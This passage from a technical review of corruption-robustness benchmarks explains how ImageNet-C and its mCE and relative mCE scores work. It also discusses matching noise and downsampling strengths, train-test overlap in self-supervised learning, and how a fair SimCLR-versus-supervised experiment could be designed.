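To compare two networks on damaged images, researchers have to choose the kinds of damage, their strengths and a way to combine the scores. These choices can change which network looks more robust. Many researchers use a ready-made benchmark, most commonly ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built it so that researchers couldn't pick the kinds of damage that suited their own method.

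### How ImageNet-C works

ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, damaged in 15 ways at five strengths each, which makes 75 damaged copies of the whole set. The 15 kinds of damage fall into four groups. Hendrycks and Dietterich also made one extra kind for each group, which doesn't count towards the score.

| Group | Scored | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle |
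| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG | Saturation |

Shot noise imitates the graininess caused by light arriving in discrete particles. Elastic distortion stretches or squeezes small regions, and spatter imitates rain or mud on the lens. Where possible, the program varies the damage from image to image, so that no two photographs have the same fog, for example. It saves the results as lightly compressed JPEGs, so even the noise images contain a little JPEG damage.

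Hendrycks and Dietterich allow researchers to train on ImageNet's clean training set and any other data, but discourage training on the benchmark's 15 scored corruptions and ask anyone who does to state it clearly. They allow other distortions, such as uniform noise, and ordinary augmentations, such as crops and flips. Without this restriction, a network could score well by learning the 15 corruptions individually, and its score wouldn't predict its accuracy on corruptions it hasn't been trained on. Researchers can use the four held-out corruptions to adjust a method before the final test.

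The held-out corruptions can also serve as the test. In *BIRD* (2025), Pogoncheff and Beyeler trained "teacher" networks on the 15 scored corruptions. They then trained "student" networks on clean images only, with an extra loss term that made the relations between a student's features resemble those in its teacher. Because the teachers were trained on the scored corruptions, the researchers tested the students on clean images and the four held-out corruptions. One student's average accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 51.3% to 54.8%.

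### Corruption error and its relative version

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich scale each one by the errors of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. If *E*(*s*, *c*) is a network's error rate on corruption *c* at strength *s*, its corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E(s,c)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}(s,c)}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

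A network can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on any images. Relative mCE therefore counts only the errors that the damage adds. It subtracts the clean error at every strength:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left[E(s,c)-E_{\text{clean}}\right]}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left[E^{\text{AlexNet}}(s,c)-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right]}$$

The two scores can rank the same pair of networks in opposite orders. An example with invented figures uses a small benchmark with only noise and pixelation, and two networks whose clean accuracies are typical of a supervised and a contrastive ResNet-50. The errors are averages over the five strengths.

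| Network | Clean error | Error, noise | Error, pixelation | mCE | Relative mCE | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44% | 90% | 70% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 64.3% |
| Supervised | 24% | 74% | 54% | 79.7 | 112.0 | 52.6% |
| Contrastive | 36% | 80% | 60% | 87.3 | 94.0 | 53.1% |

The supervised network's corruption error is 74/90 = 82.2% for noise and 54/70 = 77.1% for pixelation, so its mCE is 79.7%. Noise adds 50 points to its error and 46 to AlexNet's, while pixelation adds 30 and 26, so its relative mCE is the average of 50/46 and 30/26, or 112.0%. The supervised network has the better mCE, but the contrastive network has a much better relative mCE. On the relative drop in accuracy, which earlier sections used, the supervised network is only slightly better.

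Relative mCE and the relative drop give different results because the relative drop divides a network's loss of accuracy by its own clean accuracy, while relative mCE divides that loss by AlexNet's. Relative mCE therefore does not adjust for a weak network having fewer points to lose. In this example, AlexNet loses nearly two thirds of its accuracy but still scores better than the supervised network on relative mCE.

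Real networks show the same reversal. Hendrycks and Dietterich report an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0 for a ResNet-50, while AlexNet scores 100 on both. They conclude that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two networks. But AlexNet's clean error was 43.5%, so corruption could raise it by at most 56.5 points, compared with 76.1 for the ResNet-50. Part of AlexNet's better relative score may come from this limit. It doesn't explain every case, because DenseNet-121 made slightly more errors than the ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%) and still had a clearly better relative mCE (92.8).

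Contrastive networks often have lower clean accuracy than supervised ones, so relative mCE tends to favour them. A fair report would give the clean error and the raw error for each corruption at each strength, so that readers could calculate relative mCE and other summary scores.

Reporting raw errors would also prevent confusion between scaled and unscaled figures, which may have affected the study by Islam and colleagues. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) reports an average unscaled error of 65.0% over the 15 corruptions and an mCE of 82.4 for an ordinary network, so the unscaled error is roughly 0.79 times the mCE. By this conversion, the 60.8% that Islam and colleagues give for their plain cross-entropy network corresponds to an mCE of about 77, close to the 78.5 they give for a published ResNet-50. If their puzzling 68.9 for the strongly augmented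 network is an mCE, it corresponds to an unscaled error of about 54%, almost the same as the 54.3% of the network that also learned from MoCo v2's loss. Augmentation alone would then account for the whole gain on ImageNet-C too. However, the study also gives 68.9 as MoCo v2's own unscaled error, so the figure for the augmented network may be a copying mistake.

### Impulse noise and pixelation

Two of the 15 corruptions, impulse noise and pixelation, correspond closely to salt-and-pepper noise and downsampling. Impulse noise is the colour version of salt-and-pepper noise. The released ImageNet-C code draws the noise separately for each colour channel of each pixel, as Cole and colleagues did. Pixelation shrinks a 224-pixel image by averaging and then enlarges it again, which leaves visible square blocks.

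The table gives the settings from the code. The last two columns are root-mean-square errors for the illustrative 1/*f*² image from the background section, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column assumes a clean reduction to the same size, but the averaging in ImageNet-C produces slightly larger errors.

| Strength | Values changed by impulse noise | Width after shrinking | Finest wave the grid can hold | Error, noise | Error, clean reduction |
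|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 134 pixels | 67 cycles | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 6% | 112 pixels | 56 cycles | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 9% | 89 pixels | 44 cycles | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 17% | 67 pixels | 33 cycles | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 27% | 56 pixels | 28 cycles | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The 1% noise in Cole and colleagues' experiment was therefore a third of ImageNet-C's mildest setting. Their 2x and 4x downsampling reduced resolution as much as ImageNet-C's pixelation at strengths 2 and 5, respectively. The noise may have been weaker still when it reached the network if the researchers added it at the photographs' original size. Shrinking a 448-pixel crop to 224 with proper filtering averages about four pixels into one, which leaves about a quarter of the noise energy.

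The finding that SimCLR tolerates noise in its training images thus applies to noise weaker than any in ImageNet-C, and does not establish what would happen at noise levels of 10% or 27%. This doesn't change the loss measured from downsampling, but the contrast between noise and downsampling may partly reflect the strengths that the researchers chose.

ImageNet-C has the opposite imbalance. Its noise causes larger errors than its pixelation at nearly every strength, and about twice the error at strength 5. This fits the results of Yin and colleagues, whose ordinary supervised ResNet-50 did much worse under impulse noise than under pixelation. A reader who saw only the ImageNet-C scores might conclude that noise is the more harmful kind of damage, which is the reverse of what Cole and colleagues' results alone would suggest.

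The earlier comparison between JPEG and 2x downsampling doesn't have this weakness. ImageNet-C uses JPEG qualities of 25, 18, 15, 10 and 7. Cole and colleagues' JPEG quality of 10 therefore matches strength 4, while their 2x downsampling matches only strength 2. SimCLR still lost far less accuracy from JPEG than from downsampling.

### What equal strength means

An obvious way to match noise with downsampling is to give them the same root-mean-square error. On the illustrative image, cleanly halving the resolution produces the same error as 2.6% noise, and cleanly quartering it produces the same error as 5.2% noise. Both noise levels are near the mild end of ImageNet-C.

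Matching noise to reduced resolution by how much detail remains usable gives a very different answer. Halving the resolution removes every horizontal or vertical wave above 56 cycles per image, and noise in about 10% of the values masks the same waves. Quartering the resolution lowers the limit to 28 cycles, and matching that would take noise in about 42% of the values, more than ImageNet-C's strongest setting. The match isn't exact, because a network can sometimes average out noise, as in the stripe example, but can't restore detail that is gone.

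Corruptions that change pixel values by the same amount can also differ in how much they damage what the picture shows. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a photograph of a rose hip, changed in four ways with the same maximum change per pixel value. The photograph still showed a rose hip after Gaussian noise, motion blur or a change in saturation, but not after it was shifted toward a picture from another category.

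They propose measuring a change δ by how far it moves the image towards other categories. If *u* is a direction from the image *x* towards an image of another category, and *g*(*x*, *u*) is the distance in that direction before the true category changes, their measure is

$$d(x,\delta) = \max_u \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u\rangle, 0)}{g(x,u)}$$

The inner product ⟨δ, *u*⟩ is the length of the part of δ that points along *u*. If the boundary is 10 units away and δ moves the image 2 units towards it, that direction contributes 0.2 to the score. The directions are estimated from labelled training images. Large noise may still score low because it is spread almost equally across all directions. The score could help to exclude damage that changes the correct answer, but it doesn't measure how hard it is to learn from the remaining detail, so it can't by itself match noise with downsampling in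 a pretraining experiment.

A third way to match corruptions is by their effect on a reference network, as corruption error does. We can apply this to Cole and colleagues' results by dividing SimCLR's loss in points by the supervised network's. The ratio is 1.4 for JPEG, 3.2 for noise, 7.0 for 2x downsampling and 5.2 for 4x downsampling. Downsampling still stands out, but by much less than in the raw losses. The ratio for noise is imprecise because the supervised network lost only 0.9 points.

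No single definition of equal strength is right, so the safest approach is to test each corruption at several strengths and compare the accuracy curves. If SimCLR lost more accuracy than a supervised network at every strength of downsampling but at no strength of noise, the result wouldn't depend on how noise strengths were matched to downsampling strengths.

### Training that resembles the test

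The rule against training on the test corruptions doesn't cover augmentations that resemble them. SimCLR's colour distortion changes brightness and contrast, both of which ImageNet-C tests. Its usual recipe also includes Gaussian blur, which is similar to defocus blur and less similar to glass, motion and zoom blur. Six of the 15 scored corruptions therefore have at least a rough counterpart in SimCLR's training, and two of the held-out corruptions, Gaussian blur and saturation, have an almost exact counterpart. A supervised network trained with only crops and flips gets none of these augmentations. If SimCLR scored better on ImageNet-C, it would be necessary to check that the advantage didn't come entirely from the six scored corruptions that resemble its augmentations.

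*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) measures how close the nearest augmented training images come to a corruption in a network's feature space, a quantity called minimal sample distance. This distance correlates with the error on the corruption, at least on CIFAR-10. An augmentation may therefore improve a benchmark score because it happens to produce images like the test images, without making the network more robust to other damage.

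The paper's remedy is a second set of ten corruptions, ImageNet-C̄ (pronounced "C-bar"), which includes checkerboards, sparkles, concentric waves, single-frequency waves, and the bending of light by water. According to Muthukumar and colleagues, its makers picked the ten from a larger collection. A method that has learned something general should do well on both sets.

ImageNet-C̄ also helps answer questions about fine detail. All three kinds of noise in ImageNet-C have about equal power at every frequency, while ImageNet-C̄ includes brown noise, with most of its power at low frequencies, and blue noise, with most at high frequencies. Comparing a network's scores on these two would show whether it is sensitive to noise in general or mainly to false fine detail. But noise can't replace a test that removes real detail, and none of the ten corruptions in ImageNet-C̄ is a plain loss of resolution.

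Self-supervised learning makes the training rule harder to enforce, because a network can learn from damaged images without labels. *Self-Soupervision* (Fuller, Green and Shelhamer, 2026) measured how much this helps. The researchers continued the self-supervised training of an MAE-pretrained transformer on unlabelled images, then fine-tuned it on clean labelled ones. They did this several times and averaged the weights of the resulting networks. The averaged network was 32.3% accurate on ImageNet-C when the unlabelled images came from ImageNet's ordinary training set, and 35.7% accurate when they came from ImageNet-C itself. In the second case, the researchers trained on the even-numbered test images and tested on the odd-numbered ones, so training on the same kinds of damage raised the score even without labels for the damaged images or access to the exact test images.

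The same thing can happen by accident when a model learns from web images, many of which are blurred, grainy or heavily compressed. A good ImageNet-C score may then reflect familiarity with such corruptions rather than general robustness. This is another reason the ImageNet-C scores of DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned largely from web images, are hard to interpret.

*LAION-C* (2025) offers a benchmark for such models, with six artificial distortions designed to be unusual even in web-scale training sets. It also compares the models with people tested in a psychophysics laboratory, and finds that the best models now match or beat the best human observers. This extends a similar finding from the 2021 Tübingen study to distortions that the models are much less likely to have seen in training.

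LAION-C may be harder than ImageNet-C, so a model's lower score on it doesn't prove that the model relied on corruptions it had seen in training. A network that never saw web images can help to separate these two explanations. Fuller and colleagues' supervised baseline, which started from the same MAE network and used only ImageNet, scored 30.9% on ImageNet-C and 22.1% on LAION-C. Exposure to web images can't explain this drop of nearly nine points, so a web-trained model's drop would have to be larger before it could be attributed to the training data. Further training on unlabelled LAION-C images raised accuracy by about seven points, so LAION-C will also remain useful only while its distortions stay out of training sets.

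### Damage that hides the object

Hendrycks and Dietterich describe ImageNet-C's corruption strengths as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing". At the strongest impulse noise, each channel value has a 73% chance of being unchanged, so only 39% of pixels keep all three values (0.73³). At spatial frequencies above about 35 cycles per image, this noise is stronger than the illustrative image itself, which leaves nearly as little usable detail as cutting the resolution to a quarter.

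Damage this strong can remove the information a network needs. If no observer can tell what a picture shows, a wrong answer doesn't measure robustness. Including such pictures in the average also makes networks look more alike than they are. If two networks both fall to 2% accuracy at strength 5 but differ by 15 points at strength 3, weighting both strengths equally shrinks the useful difference. Human answers to the same pictures, as in the Tübingen experiments and LAION-C, show which pictures are still recognisable.

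A related question is whether a network has lost the category or still holds it in features that the classifier can't read. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, provide some evidence on this, although their benchmark tests methods of editing features and not robustness as such. They used ten ImageNet categories and pairs of images, one clean and one with an ImageNet-C corruption. From such pairs they found a direction *v* in feature space that indicates the corruption. They then removed that direction from the features *h*:

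$$\bar{h} = h - (v^\top h)\,v$$

Here *v* has length 1, so the formula changes *h* only along *v*. In tests with SigLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, most methods found a direction that detected shot noise or glass blur almost perfectly, but removing that direction hardly improved accuracy. In the main results, the best method for each corruption recovered 7% of the accuracy lost to shot noise and 19% of the accuracy lost to glass blur.

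A corruption therefore doesn't just shift all the features by the same amount, since subtracting such a shift would have restored most of the accuracy. But the experiment can't show whether the images had lost the necessary detail or the network had failed to use it. Training a new classifier on features of damaged images would help to distinguish these explanations, because accuracy would recover only if the features still contained the information.

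### Averages that hide opposite effects

An mCE combines 15 results, and a change that helps with some corruptions may harm others. This happens in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, which trains networks on images that another network has altered to make them hard to classify. The table compares ordinary training with two versions of this method. The group errors are unscaled.

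| Training | Clean accuracy | mCE | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 82.4 | 76.0% | 71.4% | 53.1% | 62.2% |
| Altered by a U-Net | 70.6% | 83.5 | 85.3% | 78.1% | 49.4% | 56.1% |
| Altered by a VQ-VAE | 60.3% | 78.3 | 72.7% | 66.8% | 58.8% | 52.0% |

With the U-Net, the error rose by 9.2 points under noise and 6.7 under blur, but fell by 3.6 under weather and 6.2 under digital damage. These changes mostly cancelled out, so mCE changed by only 1.1 points. The VQ-VAE version had the best mCE of the three, but on clean images it was 14.5 points less accurate than ordinary training, so it would be a worse choice for an engineer whose camera usually takes clean pictures.

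Standard architectures can also rank differently on noise and on pixelation. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, a VGG-19 network with batch normalisation had a slightly lower corruption error than a ResNet-18 on impulse noise (88 against 91) but a higher one on pixelation (85 against 80). The VGG-19 had the lower mCE, so the average would mislead an engineer who cared mainly about low resolution. Batch normalisation also had a large effect. Without it, the VGG-19's corruption error on pixelation was 102, slightly worse than AlexNet's, even though it made far fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images.

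The average depends on which corruptions the designers included. Noise makes up a fifth of mCE and pixelation a fifteenth. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but no occlusion, translation or rotation, and builds a different benchmark for this reason. Islam and colleagues averaged the four groups instead of the 15 corruptions, which raises the weight of noise from a fifth to a quarter. A network that tolerates noise but needs fine detail could rank above or below another depending on these weights, so any comparison on this question has to report noise and pixelation separately.

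### Rankings that change between test sets

The choice of self-supervised method can affect the comparison as much as the choice of test. In *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) trained a linear layer on clean ImageNet images on top of each of twelve published self-supervised ResNet-50s. They then tested the networks on the ImageNet validation set and five related sets: ImageNet ReaL, which has the same photographs with corrected labels; ImageNet v2, which has new photographs collected in the same way; ImageNet-R; ImageNet-A; and a set of black-and-white sketches. The table gives accuracies for five of the networks, with their rank among all twelve in brackets.

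| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Sketches | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.1% (1) | 18.9% (7) | 19.2% (8) | 2.3% (3) |
| SwAV | 75.0% (2) | 18.7% (8) | 19.3% (7) | 2.4% (2) |
| MoCo | 74.4% (3) | 24.4% (1) | 26.1% (1) | 1.8% (4) |
| BYOL | 73.1% (6) | 20.6% (2) | 21.4% (3) | 1.6% (6) |
| SimCLR | 67.5% (10) | 15.1% (12) | 15.2% (12) | 1.1% (12) |

Accuracy on ImageNet correlated almost perfectly with accuracy on ReaL and v2 (0.99), but only at about 0.6 with accuracy on the other three sets. DINO fell from first place to seventh on ImageNet-R and eighth on sketches, while MoCo rose to first on both.

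Some of these changes in rank reflect only small differences in score. On ImageNet-R, the networks in fifth to eighth place scored within 0.3 points of one another, and the sampling error of a single score is about 0.2 points. MoCo's lead of almost four points, however, is too large to be chance. On ImageNet-A, all twelve networks scored below 4%, because its makers chose photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong.

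Combining the sets into one score doesn't remove the problem, because the ranking can depend on how they are combined. Ozbulak and colleagues tried an average weighted by the number of images and a geometric mean, which multiplies the accuracies and is therefore very sensitive to low scores. OBoW, a method that predicts a summary of an image's local features, came seventh by the weighted average but first by the geometric mean, because it scored 3.3% on ImageNet-A when most others scored under 2.5%.

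The researchers found no link between these results and their four families of methods, but with only twelve networks, trained with different recipes, they could have missed one. DINO and SwAV both train on many small crops, and small crops are known to increase texture bias in supervised networks. This may be why both networks did badly on drawings and sketches, which lack ordinary texture, though the paper doesn't test this.

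The study is relevant to every comparison that uses one or two networks to represent self-supervised learning, although it includes no damaged images and no supervised network. A researcher who chose MoCo and BYOL could reach a different conclusion on sketches from one who chose DINO and SwAV, even with the same supervised network for comparison. SimCLR, the method in Cole and colleagues' corruption experiment, did worst of the twelve on each of the three sets least like ImageNet.

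### A fair comparison

A fair test of SimCLR against supervised learning would use the same architecture, ImageNet photographs and augmentations for both. Colour distortion and blur could both affect the result, so researchers would need to train with each objective both with and without blur. They should also match the length of training, or at least train the supervised network for both 90 and 1,000 passes through the data, to find out whether longer exposure to damaged images is harmful in itself. Adding MoCo v2, which also learns from negatives, and BYOL, which doesn't, would show whether a result applies only to SimCLR.

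The damage should cover both ways of matching strengths described above. On the illustrative image, noise at about 3% and 5% has the same error as clean 2x and 4x downsampling, and noise at about 10% and 40% leaves a similar range of usable frequencies. Each network then needs nine pretraining runs: one on clean images, four with these noise levels, two with different levels of pixelation and two with different levels of clean low-pass filtering. With two objectives and three random seeds, a single augmentation recipe takes 54 runs. That is a lot of compute on the full ImageNet, so a pilot on ImageNet-100 would be sensible.

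Comparisons should use the same kind of linear probe for every network, with nearest-neighbour scores as a check. Varying which images are damaged separates explanations that a single experiment would mix together.

| Pretraining images | Images used to train the probe | Test images | Likely cause of a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Damaged | The damage changes the features in ways the classifier hasn't learned |
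| Clean | Damaged | Damaged | The features no longer separate the categories well |
| Damaged | Clean | Clean | The network learned poor features, or features that suit only damaged images |
| Damaged | Damaged | Damaged | The network learned poor features, or the images lack the necessary detail |

The first two rows need no extra pretraining, because they use the networks trained on clean images. The last two rows would show how much of SimCLR's drop in accuracy in Cole and colleagues' experiment came from the change to sharp images. If the supervised network still scores well on the damaged images in the last row, those images contain enough detail to recognise the categories.

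Pixelation alone can't show whether a network needs fine detail, because it adds false patterns as well as removing true ones. When a program averages 4-by-4 blocks, a horizontal wave of 42 cycles per image should disappear, but about 32% of its strength survives as a false wave of 14 cycles. Enlarging the result then adds the edges of the blocks. A low-pass filter removes the detail without either side effect. It takes the Fourier transform of the image *x*, keeps the frequencies that the smaller grid could hold, and transforms the result back:

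$$x_{\text{low}} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\left(M \odot \mathcal{F}(x)\right), \qquad M(u,v) = \begin{cases}1 & |u|,|v| < N/(2k)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *k* is the downsampling factor and *N* is the width of the image in pixels. A gradual cut-off largely avoids the faint ripples that an abrupt one leaves beside strong edges. If training on the filtered images lowers SimCLR's accuracy about as much as training on the pixelated ones, missing detail is the main cause. If it lowers accuracy much less, the main cause is the blocks and false patterns in the pixelated images.
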